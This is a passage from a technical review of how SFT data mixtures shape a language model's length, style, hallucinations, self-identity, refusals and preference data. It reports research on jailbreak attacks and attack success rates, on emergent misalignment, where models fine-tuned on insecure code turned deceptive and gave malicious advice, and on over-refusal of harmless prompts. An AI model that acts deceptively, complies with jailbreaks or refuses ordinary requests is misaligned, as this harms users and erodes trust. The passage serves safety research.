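A model learns how long its answers should be mainly from the end marker in the training examples. At every position, it assigns some probability to stopping. If that probability were always 1 in 30, answers would average 30 tokens, roughly the average in FLAN, while 1 in 360 would give roughly the ShareGPT average of 360. The model also learns layout from the examples. When thousands of them open with an overview and continue with a list, it becomes more likely to begin its own answers that way, whatever the subject.

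Mixing long and short answers can make a model worse at chat than training on the long answers alone. In the 2023 experiment, a model trained only on OpenAssistant had a chat score of 58.1%, while one trained on the human mixture that contained it scored 35.0%. OpenAssistant supplied about 14% of that mixture's examples but more than 40% of the text in its answers. The short answers may have had a large effect because each answer ends only once, so their number matters more for learning when to stop than their share of the tokens.

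Ettinger and colleagues found that a model can keep skills from one round of SFT while a later round replaces its style. They trained an intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct twice, once from the base model and once from a checkpoint that had already learned to write long reasoning before each answer. Starting from the reasoning checkpoint raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. MATH rose from 60.3 to 65.9 and IFEval from 81.0 to 84.7, but the chat score barely changed (27.0 to 27.1). The answers were about as short as those from the model trained from the base model, and they no longer included long reasoning. The reasoning checkpoint had trained on over two million additional examples, which helps explain the better skills but makes the complete change of style more striking.

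Automated judges still tend to favour length. AlpacaEval 2, the chat test used for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, corrects its win rate for length, which is one reason its numbers can't be compared with those from 2023. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same tendency in the model that judged their preference data. When they limited this tendency in the next training stage, the resulting model wrote shorter answers and did worse on some maths tests, where long working helps, but their own testers almost uniformly preferred it. A small group of developers isn't representative of users, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people share an automated judge's bias towards long answers.

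### Copying a stronger model's style without its accuracy

In early 2023, many people expected open models to catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT output that was already public. The data consisted of about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 from Discord chatbots.

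In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, while moving to a larger base model did.

One example shows how raters could miss the difference. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitation model's answer had the same layout and an equally authoritative tone but was completely wrong.

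SFT makes this outcome likely because the model practises producing the same opening phrases and list markers across thousands of examples, while a particular fact might appear only once. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability tokens, such as numbers and code, from style tokens, such as "wait" and "but". It argues that learning a teacher's style is easy and mostly harmless for a base model, but can cause problems for a student that already has its own style from earlier training. To avoid this, it has the two models take turns writing each training answer, with the teacher supplying the capability tokens and the student supplying the style tokens.

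Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics on Wikipedia. Training on these brought the imitation model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on Natural Questions. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous and varied imitation dataset or a better base model.

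*How Far Can Camels Go?* reports better results from imitation. Training on ShareGPT raised the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's knowledge score from 42.3 to 49.3 and its maths score from 14.5 to 27.0. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams tested knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, which helps show a base model what to do, while Wang and colleagues gave none. This difference can't explain the maths gain, because the base model also saw worked examples in the maths test. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can bring large gains if the data covers enough skills.

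A better teacher can also help more than additional data. In *OpenChat*, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on the GPT-4 conversations alone produced a model with an average win rate of 64.5% on three chat benchmarks, against 52.7% for ordinary SFT on the full set, although one benchmark showed almost no difference. But the paper also supports the warning about style. On a collection of standardised exams, all the other tuned models in its comparison scored below the Llama 2 base model, even though several did well in chat.

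Both conditions that Gudibande and colleagues named have since been met, at least in mathematics. Their largest dataset had 150 million tokens, while Rufus-Air, which did so well at competition maths after SFT alone, used 180 times as many and a far stronger base model. Its data also contained long written reasoning, which ChatGPT's answers of 2023 mostly lacked.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much that reasoning helps a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on questions and final answers gave a GSM8K score of 3.4%, while training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave scores between 52% and 55%. The untuned model scored under 1%, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected form, so some of the gain may reflect skill it already had. On the harder MATH test, the reasoning helped much less, with scores of 12% to 16% compared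 with 11% for final answers alone.

Very small models still show the old pattern. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to teach small models a stronger model's habits of hedging and checking its work. The small models picked up the opening phrases, the hedges and the wording of self-correction, but not the ability behind them. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HumanEval fell from 36% to 28%. The paper found a similar failure in three model families.

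As models get stronger, they eventually run out of good examples to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse, even though the same answers were useful as one side of a preference pair. Whether a stronger teacher helps also depends on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, reports that Mistral's smaller model was the better teacher during pretraining, while a more capable one was better during post-training.

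Training on a teacher's answers can shift a student's behaviour as well as improve its skills, even when the answers are filtered for correctness. *Imprinting* (2026) found this in experiments with teachers that differed in how they weighed safety against pragmatism. Students from other model families trained on only the teachers' correct answers to ordinary tasks.

### Confident errors about unfamiliar facts

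Example answers also teach a model how certain to sound. Suppose a dataset includes a question about when an obscure bridge opened, and the answer confidently states the year. If the base model knows the year, it learns to report what it knows. If it doesn't, it can only memorise the year for that bridge, and the lesson it can apply to other questions is to state a definite year confidently. It may then do this for other bridges whether or not it knows when they opened.

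Answers from a stronger model make this more likely because the stronger model knows many things the student doesn't. Answers from human experts carry the same risk.

This would explain the hallucinations that *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* links to new knowledge at this stage, but the experiments on mixtures offer only indirect support. Gudibande and colleagues found that accuracy on Natural Questions stayed flat or fell as the amount of general ChatGPT data grew, though the answers still sounded authoritative. But they attribute such declines to the shift towards a conversational style, and they didn't check which facts the base model already knew. An experiment has to sort the training questions by whether the base model can answer them before tuning to isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts.

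In their narrow experiment, training on 6,000 factual questions made the model much more accurate. This need not contradict the idea, since the questions probably helped the model use facts it had learned in pretraining, as multi-step questions did for the news events in Raghavendra and colleagues' study. Accuracy is also a poor measure of this problem because it counts a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses at everything can therefore score higher and still mislead its users more often.

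Changing the mixture does little to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. In the Tülu 3 ablations, the score for recalling facts stayed between 28.9 and 29.5 whichever group of data the researchers removed. The mixture can have more effect on how a model handles popular myths. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training a 13-billion-parameter model on ShareGPT raised its share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 23.6% to 60.0%. The base model's training data probably included both the myths and the corrections, so the model may only need to learn which to give. Larger models stated more correct facts on this test, but they also hedged more often, so their scores hardly improved.

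Models can make similar errors even when the source text contains the facts. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student model on 401 news articles that a larger teacher model had annotated and summarised. The student of a teacher that reasoned before answering wrote better summaries than the student of an ordinary teacher of the same size. But its summaries passed a check for faithfulness to the article 73.1% of the time, against 77.8% for the other student. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), so the safest reading is that the better-written summaries were no more faithful.

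Developers can include examples in which the model declines questions it can't answer, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4, but the examples have to match that model's limits. A question that is too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, and training the large one to decline it would keep it from giving an answer it could have given.

### Claiming to be another company's model

A dataset of ChatGPT's answers is likely to contain some in which ChatGPT gives its own name or mentions OpenAI. The loss treats these sentences like any others, so a model trained on them can learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) to make models reveal information about their identity, as one sign of how heavily they were trained on another model's outputs.

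A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned the name during pretraining, because people had posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web by 2023. The wrong name therefore doesn't prove that the developer deliberately copied another model.

The simplest precaution is to filter the data, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3 by searching all their datasets for keywords such as "OpenAI". But a keyword search can discard an ordinary answer about OpenAI's history and miss an answer that describes the model without naming it.

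Filtering also doesn't supply correct answers about the model, and public datasets that predate Tülu 3 couldn't include its name. Lambert and colleagues wrote answers by hand to 24 "hardcoded" prompts, presumably about the model itself, and included each one ten times. These 240 examples were less than 0.03% of the mixture.

Ettinger and colleagues combined the same two methods for Olmo 3. The data for its reasoning models includes 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. Before training the 32-billion-parameter version, the team removed answers that gave the model another identity, along with prompts that didn't suit a text model, such as requests for a photo. This mixture was about 14,600 examples smaller than the one for the 7-billion-parameter version. The team also filtered out mentions of other models' cutoff dates, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese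 political values. Much of the reasoning came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so Olmo could have learned these traits from them as well as a wrong name.

For MobileLLM-Pro, the small model for phones, Huber and colleagues added a separate final stage that used synthetic data with both SFT and DPO to improve the model's safety and the way it identifies itself. They accepted lower benchmark scores in return, but do not quantify this trade-off. Because the stage had both aims, it is also unclear how much of the loss came from teaching the model its name. A few hundred examples like Olmo's might have lowered scores much less.

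## How the mixture affects safety and refusals

A model learns when to refuse harmful requests mostly after pretraining. Developers track the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Training that lowers one rate often raises the other.

### What safety examples contribute

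About 12% of the prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture teach the model to refuse or to handle a difficult request with care. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 prompts each, covering both harmful and harmless situations. The other 10,983 come from CoCoNot, which also includes harmless requests that a model should not simply comply with, such as questions with missing information.

When Ai2 removed all three safety datasets and repeated SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of the 11 other scores fell by only about 0.6 points, so the safety data had little overall effect on other skills. The knowledge, chat and GSM8K scores each moved by less than a point. The largest losses outside safety were just under two points, in programming, reading comprehension and following checkable instructions.

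The model scored 74.7 on safety without any dedicated safety data, which suggests that it also learned refusals from the rest of the mixture. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in the remaining data, and both models refuse some requests. But ordinary chat data may weaken refusals slightly. When Ai2 removed WildChat and kept the safety data, the safety score rose to 95.2.

WildJailbreak's developers tested which kinds of safety example matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals filtered out, plus up to 200,000 examples from their own dataset. That dataset has four types of prompt: direct harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. It pairs the harmful prompts with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers.

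| Safety data added | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Practice at refusing direct requests gave little protection against jailbreaks, and practice on jailbreaks gave only partial protection against direct requests.

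When trained without the harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the requests that looked like jailbreaks but were harmless. This happens because, if every training prompt in a certain style is answered with a refusal, the model can lower its SFT loss by refusing all prompts in that style, regardless of their content. When the training data also includes harmless prompts in that style with helpful answers, refusing them increases the loss. Ai2 likewise found that contrasting pairs of prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped to stop Tülu 3 from refusing safe requests.

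### How much safety data a mixture needs

A little safety data can be enough for simple cases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, typically without losing general ability. Protecting against jailbreaks takes more data. WildJailbreak's developers saw a clear improvement from 2,000 safety examples, but they used up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 general ones, to get satisfactory responses to more than 95% of prompts. They counted both refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones as satisfactory.

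Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data grew, Meta's safety reward model scored the answers higher, and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score hardly changed, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data already in the mixture. Meta places this experiment in the RLHF stage but also describes training the pretrained model for two epochs, which sounds more like SFT, so it is unclear which stage the result applies to.

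Over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data. Even with all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness tests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Measuring over-refusal only on ordinary requests would have missed most of the problem.

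For Llama 3, Meta studied the balance between adversarial and "borderline" prompts during SFT. Borderline prompts closely resemble adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer, and Meta used more of them in the riskier areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety. Meta also found it harder to avoid both harmful answers and false refusals in smaller models, which were worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The right proportion may therefore differ between models in the same family.

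Llama 3's safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, so Meta collected safety data for each language it supported. Meta also found that the quality of safety data generally mattered more than the quantity. Human-written examples from its vendors contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety policy was subtle.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared mixtures of 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal, keeping the base model and training settings the same. The best balance came from 1,200 of each. Equal amounts are a reasonable starting point, but a search over sets this small is weak evidence about a mixture of a million examples.

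*Safety for Whom?* (2026) shows that safety data containing only harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Qwen3-8B was trained on its own refusals of harmful political prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.1% across a range of harmful prompts, many of them outside politics. But over-refusal rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe.

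The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in a typical safe answer from the reasons for refusing. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the statements alone or on both. This held with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. One possible reason is that refusal statements are nearly identical across examples, so the model is trained to produce them on every topic, whereas the reasons depend on what the prompt asks.

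### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Some safety data is bad enough to do harm. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. The models had already had safety training, so the experiment tested whether safety data could preserve its effects, not how a base model learns to refuse.

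They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, first at random and then with their own selection method. The table gives average attack success rates across the seven tasks:

| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
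| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate, even though they made up only about 1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. WildJailbreak's developers had seen a similar effect when they tuned their base model on the preferred answers from older public safety datasets. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 66% of direct requests, compared with 59% for the model trained without safety data. The developers suggested that such datasets only record which of two answers is better, so the preferred answer may still be a bad one to imitate.

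Removing answers that don't refuse solves only part of the problem. One baseline in *DataRx* kept only harmful prompts answered with refusals, then balanced them by type of harm. With BeaverTails, this lowered Llama 3's attack success rate to 27.9%, still higher than with no safety data.

Zhang and colleagues' method looks for refusals that the model hasn't learned yet. They run 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers through the model and average its internal states for each group, layer by layer. For any prompt and answer d, they then compute a refusal score R(d), which is the similarity of d's internal state to the refusal average minus its similarity to the harmful average, averaged over all layers. The value of a safety example is

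R(prompt with the dataset's answer) − R(prompt with the model's own answer)

If the dataset's refusal scores 0.3 and the model's own answer scores −0.1, the example's value is 0.4, the difference between the two scores. The value is zero if the model already gives a refusal that scores 0.3.

A simpler test supports the idea. The researchers divided prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its training answer. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those already refused. Since the answers were identical, the difference must have come from the prompts.

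They also varied the proportion of safety data while fine-tuning on GSM8K. With random BeaverTails examples, safety got worse as the proportion rose. With Aegis, a few examples lowered attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suspect that the examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model fitted those closely and learned less about the rest. Where safety improved, over-refusal generally rose.

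These figures come from fairly aggressive fine-tuning. The researchers used the higher of two learning rates they had tried in a preliminary experiment, which was ten times the lower one. In that experiment, the higher rate damaged safety much more on most tasks, but it also gave better scores on most of them, so users have a reason to choose it.

### How harmless-looking data weakens safety

Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning chat models on Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, weakened their refusals. In the same year, He and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small part of such data. They selected 100 harmless examples that would change a model in much the same way as harmful ones. Training on these raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected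 examples were often lists, bullet points or maths questions, which a filter for harmful content would not flag.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the entire Tülu 3 mixture and called the filtered version SafeTulu. Their method scores each example by its gradient, the small changes that training on it would make to a model's weights. Training on an ordinary example may make harmful answers more likely if it changes the weights in a similar way to training on a harmful answer.

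A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, which is far too many to store for a million examples. The researchers therefore use a small model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and only its last four blocks of layers. They compress each layer's gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximate the grid as the product of two lists, u and v, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example x and a harmful answer t is

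s(x, t) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ(x) · u_ℓ(t)) × (v_ℓ(x) · v_ℓ(t))

where ℓ runs over the layers and the dots are ordinary dot products. If the two dot products at one layer are 0.6 and 0.5, that layer adds 0.3 to the score. If they are −0.6 and 0.5, the two examples would push that layer's weights in roughly opposite directions, and it subtracts 0.3.

As harmful examples, the researchers used clusters of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. They compared every Tülu 3 example with the cluster averages and removed the 20% with the highest scores, about 188,000 examples. Computing the gradients for the whole mixture took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

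They then fine-tuned four models on the filtered mixture and, for comparison, on the full mixture and on three others that were also missing 20% of the examples. One had lost a random 20%. Another had lost the examples that a language model rated least safe, and the last had lost those picked by He and colleagues' gradient method. These are the success rates of an automated attack called GCG, averaged over three training runs:

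| Model | Full Tülu 3 | Random removal | Model as judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. For the three smallest, removing examples at random did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples to remove. The result for the 8-billion-parameter model is less clear, because random removal accounts for about two points of its 4.7-point improvement. On a second attack, ActorBreaker, SafeTulu lowered success rates by 3 to 7 points, but they remained between 36% and 43%.

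Over-refusal changed little as the models became safer, so the safety gains did not come simply from refusing more. It fell slightly for three of the models and rose slightly for Olmo. It started high, at about 50% to 70% on a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The evidence that filtering also improves skills is weaker. The Qwen model's IFEval score rose from 37.2 with the full mixture to 46.1 with SafeTulu, but removing data at random raised it to 45.2. The three runs on the full mixture also varied widely (a standard error of 7.4 points), so an unusually poor run may have pulled their average down. For the other three models, the IFEval score stayed the same or fell by less than a point.

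Removing more data helped only up to a point. For the Llama 1B model, GCG's success rate fell steadily from 38.0% to 30.3% as the researchers removed up to 20% of the mixture, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. With the language model as judge, the lowest rate was 35.0%, after removing 10%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that each method eventually runs out of harmful examples and begins to remove ones that support safety.

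The filter had already removed many examples meant to teach safety, including 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix. Surprisingly, the models still became safer. Some of the removed examples may have been harmless prompts with helpful answers, which train the model to comply so that it doesn't over-refuse. A refusal might also score highly just because its prompt covers the same subject as the unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues did not test keeping all the safety data and filtering only the rest, which would show whether removing the safety examples helped, hurt or made no difference.

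The researchers also looked for patterns in what the filter removed from other sources. In NuminaMath, where the answers include running code, the removed examples contained error messages about 1.7 times as often as the kept ones. The filter also tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and word problems that carry quantities through a story, while keeping more elaborate algebra. The researchers suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they stress that these patterns are only correlations. A direct test would be to remove only the examples with error messages and train again.

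### How narrow training spreads

The examples that SafeTulu removes are scattered across a large mixture. A concentrated set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far more, even if the examples cover a narrow subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes, so the code alone was not the cause. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples imply that the assistant is helping a student or quietly harming a user.

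Reddy and colleagues review several proposed explanations. One group found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" whose activity predicts and controls the effect. Another found that different harmful datasets push models towards the same internal representation of general misalignment, and argues that broad misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than learning to misbehave on only one task.

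Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They compared Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with harmful answers that the misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a misaligned Qwen model (chance is 50%). In the original chat models, before training on the code, the figures were only 43.1% and 55.2%. The method can therefore help explain the misalignment afterwards, but in this case it would not have helped a developer much in predicting it.

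The effects of good examples can also generalise, at least to new questions of a similar kind. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which seven experts spent about a year preparing roughly 2,800 SFT examples based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The experts chose questions that existing models had answered badly, on subjects from medicine to economics. In a blind comparison on 150 new questions, expert assessors preferred the model trained with this data in 51.3% of judgements and the model trained without it in 14.4%. Adding about 5,400 preference pairs made a smaller difference (28.0% against 20.9%), which could be due to chance. A few thousand careful answers were enough to change the values a model expressed, but these answers already covered a wide range of subjects.

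Anthropic has studied whether such training also carries over to quite different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. After this training, the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

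Anthropic's later assessment was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious data, examples close to the test, taught little beyond it. The alternatives they found worked better, but on older models. Their results are a good reason to include examples that explain why a response is right, but they don't show that such examples reliably produce good behaviour everywhere. A high score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence of good behaviour in other contexts.

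### Safety data before SFT or after it

Developers also have to decide when to introduce safety data. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, introduced it before SFT, in an extra stage that continues pretraining. They collected about 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them unsafe, and had each base model write its own training text. For every prompt, the model wrote a structured document that set out the goal, relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best way to respond, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. It used the same structure for a maths problem and for an attempt to steal someone's password. A larger model checked the results, and the base model trained on the ones that passed.

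The researchers followed this with a small SFT stage of about 10,000 examples. One version had equal numbers of safety and general examples, and another had general examples only. The table compares average attack success rates with and without the extra stage:

| Model | Balanced SFT, no mid-training | Balanced SFT, mid-trained | General-only SFT, no mid-training | General-only SFT, mid-trained |
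|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.2% | 8.9% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.8% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.6% | 3.4% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

The mid-trained models were safer in every comparison and scored higher on general skills. It is less clear that their safety was more durable. Leaving safety examples out of SFT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate by 2.1 points with mid-training and 2.8 points without it, and did not raise the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model without mid-training. The difference in durability is clearer against two earlier methods that also introduce safety data before SFT. On the 4-billion-parameter model, their attack success rates were close to the new method's after balanced SFT (7.7% and 7.3%) but rose to 17.3% and 14.5% after general-only SFT. The SFT stage was about a hundredth of the size of Tülu 3's, so the experiment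 doesn't show whether the benefit would persist with a full-scale mixture.

In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter base model on the same reasoning examples in two ways. The model had an attack success rate of 22.8% after training on them as SFT data and 7.5% after training on them as mid-training data. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference must come from how the runs were set up rather than from the order of the stages, though the researchers credit the training stage. One possible cause is the loss, which in mid-training covers every token, including the user's prompt, whereas SFT usually masks the prompt.

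Harmless data mattered as much at this stage as it does in SFT. Using only unsafe prompts reduced attack success to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general skills declined. Of the proportions the researchers tried, a mix with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance.

For Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia divided the real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M between SFT and preference training. It removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the SFT half to avoid producing undesirable conversations, but kept such prompts in the preference half so that the model could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

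Filtering harmful prompts out of the SFT data makes sense when a model writes the answers. If the generator complies with a harmful request and nobody notices, SFT teaches the new model to comply too. In preference training, the same harmful answer is useful as the rejected half of a pair. Filtering prompts also takes less work than checking every answer. However, the model then trains on fewer refusals of real harmful requests before preference training begins. For Llama 2, Meta instead had annotators write a few thousand safe answers for SFT before moving its safety work to RLHF.

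Nvidia did not publish a comparison with a model that had the unsafe prompts in both stages, so the effect of its choice is unknown. That choice doesn't conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, because their pipeline checked each generated answer against a reference answer and a safety label before training on it. A developer who can make those checks has less reason to hold unsafe prompts back.

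## How the tuned model shapes preference data and the reward model

The SFT mixture can affect the reward model in two ways. The tuned model usually generates the answers that annotators compare, and the reward model often starts as a copy of the tuned model.

### Annotators can rank only what the model writes

If the tuned model writes both answers in a pair, an annotator can't choose a behaviour that the model never shows. Suppose the model learned from its SFT mixture to answer every question with a bulleted list. An annotator who would rather read a paragraph about why the sky is blue can only choose the better of two lists.

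Rare behaviours cause a milder form of the problem. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the model's answers, and the two answers in a pair are independent samples, then

chance that exactly one answer shows the behaviour = 2p(1 − p)

If a behaviour appears in half of all answers, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of two answers to a prompt will show it. That chance falls to 9.5% for a behaviour in 5% of answers, and to 0.2% for one in 0.1% of answers. Ranking more answers to each prompt makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear among them. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine at a time for InstructGPT, and with nine answers, a behaviour with a 5% share would appear at least once for 37% of prompts.

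Meta's safety comparisons for *Llama 2* show how much preference data depends on the answers the model writes. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts, chose the better of two answers and recorded whether each was safe. In 18% of pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. Both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%. Only the 18% directly train a reward model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer safer answers. A model with different safety examples in its SFT mixture would presumably have produced a different split.

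To widen the range of answers, Meta sampled the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

Developers can also avoid the limit by using other models' answers. In the Olmo 3 pairs that compare a 32-billion-parameter model's answer with a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, neither answer came from Olmo, so its SFT mixture could not affect them. But such pairs may contain few of the mistakes that the model in training makes.

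### On-policy pairs in Tülu 3

Preference data is on-policy if the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models. Lambert and colleagues used both kinds for Tülu 3.

For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of open and closed ones and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The score gap therefore varies between pairs. If the four averages were 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.75, for example, the gap could be as small as 0.5 points or as large as 1.75.

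Each on-policy pair in Tülu's preference data combines an answer from Tülu's own SFT checkpoint with one from another model, so only one side is on-policy. Prompts from the SFT mixture yielded 19,444 of these pairs and 96,911 off-policy pairs. The set labelled on-policy makes up about 7% of the 271,409 pairs in the final preference mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Lambert and colleagues tested the value of on-policy data by running DPO on three sets of pairs from the same prompts. One set was entirely off-policy, another had an answer from the SFT checkpoint in every pair, and the third combined both. Including on-policy data gave a better average score than off-policy data alone, likely because on-policy pairs change the probability of answers the model would actually write, while training on off-policy pairs may mostly adjust the probabilities of answers it would almost never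 produce.

DPO has no separate reward model, so this result is evidence about preference data in general. The researchers trained a reward model on one of their preference mixtures to compare PPO with DPO, but they trained it only once and did not vary the share of on-policy data.

The SFT mixture also supplies some of the prompts for the preference data. The researchers compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT mixture with prompts from the same datasets that they had left out of SFT, and the unused prompts gave slightly better results. Their best mixture combined both. Adding new prompts improved the results, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. When they expanded the public UltraFeedback dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining its answers, the average score stayed about the same.

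Data that helps in SFT may not help in preference training. Lambert and colleagues made persona-based preference pairs for following exact instructions, mathematics and programming. Only the pairs for following exact instructions improved the skill they targeted. The other two sets slightly lowered the average score, although mathematics data had been very useful in SFT.

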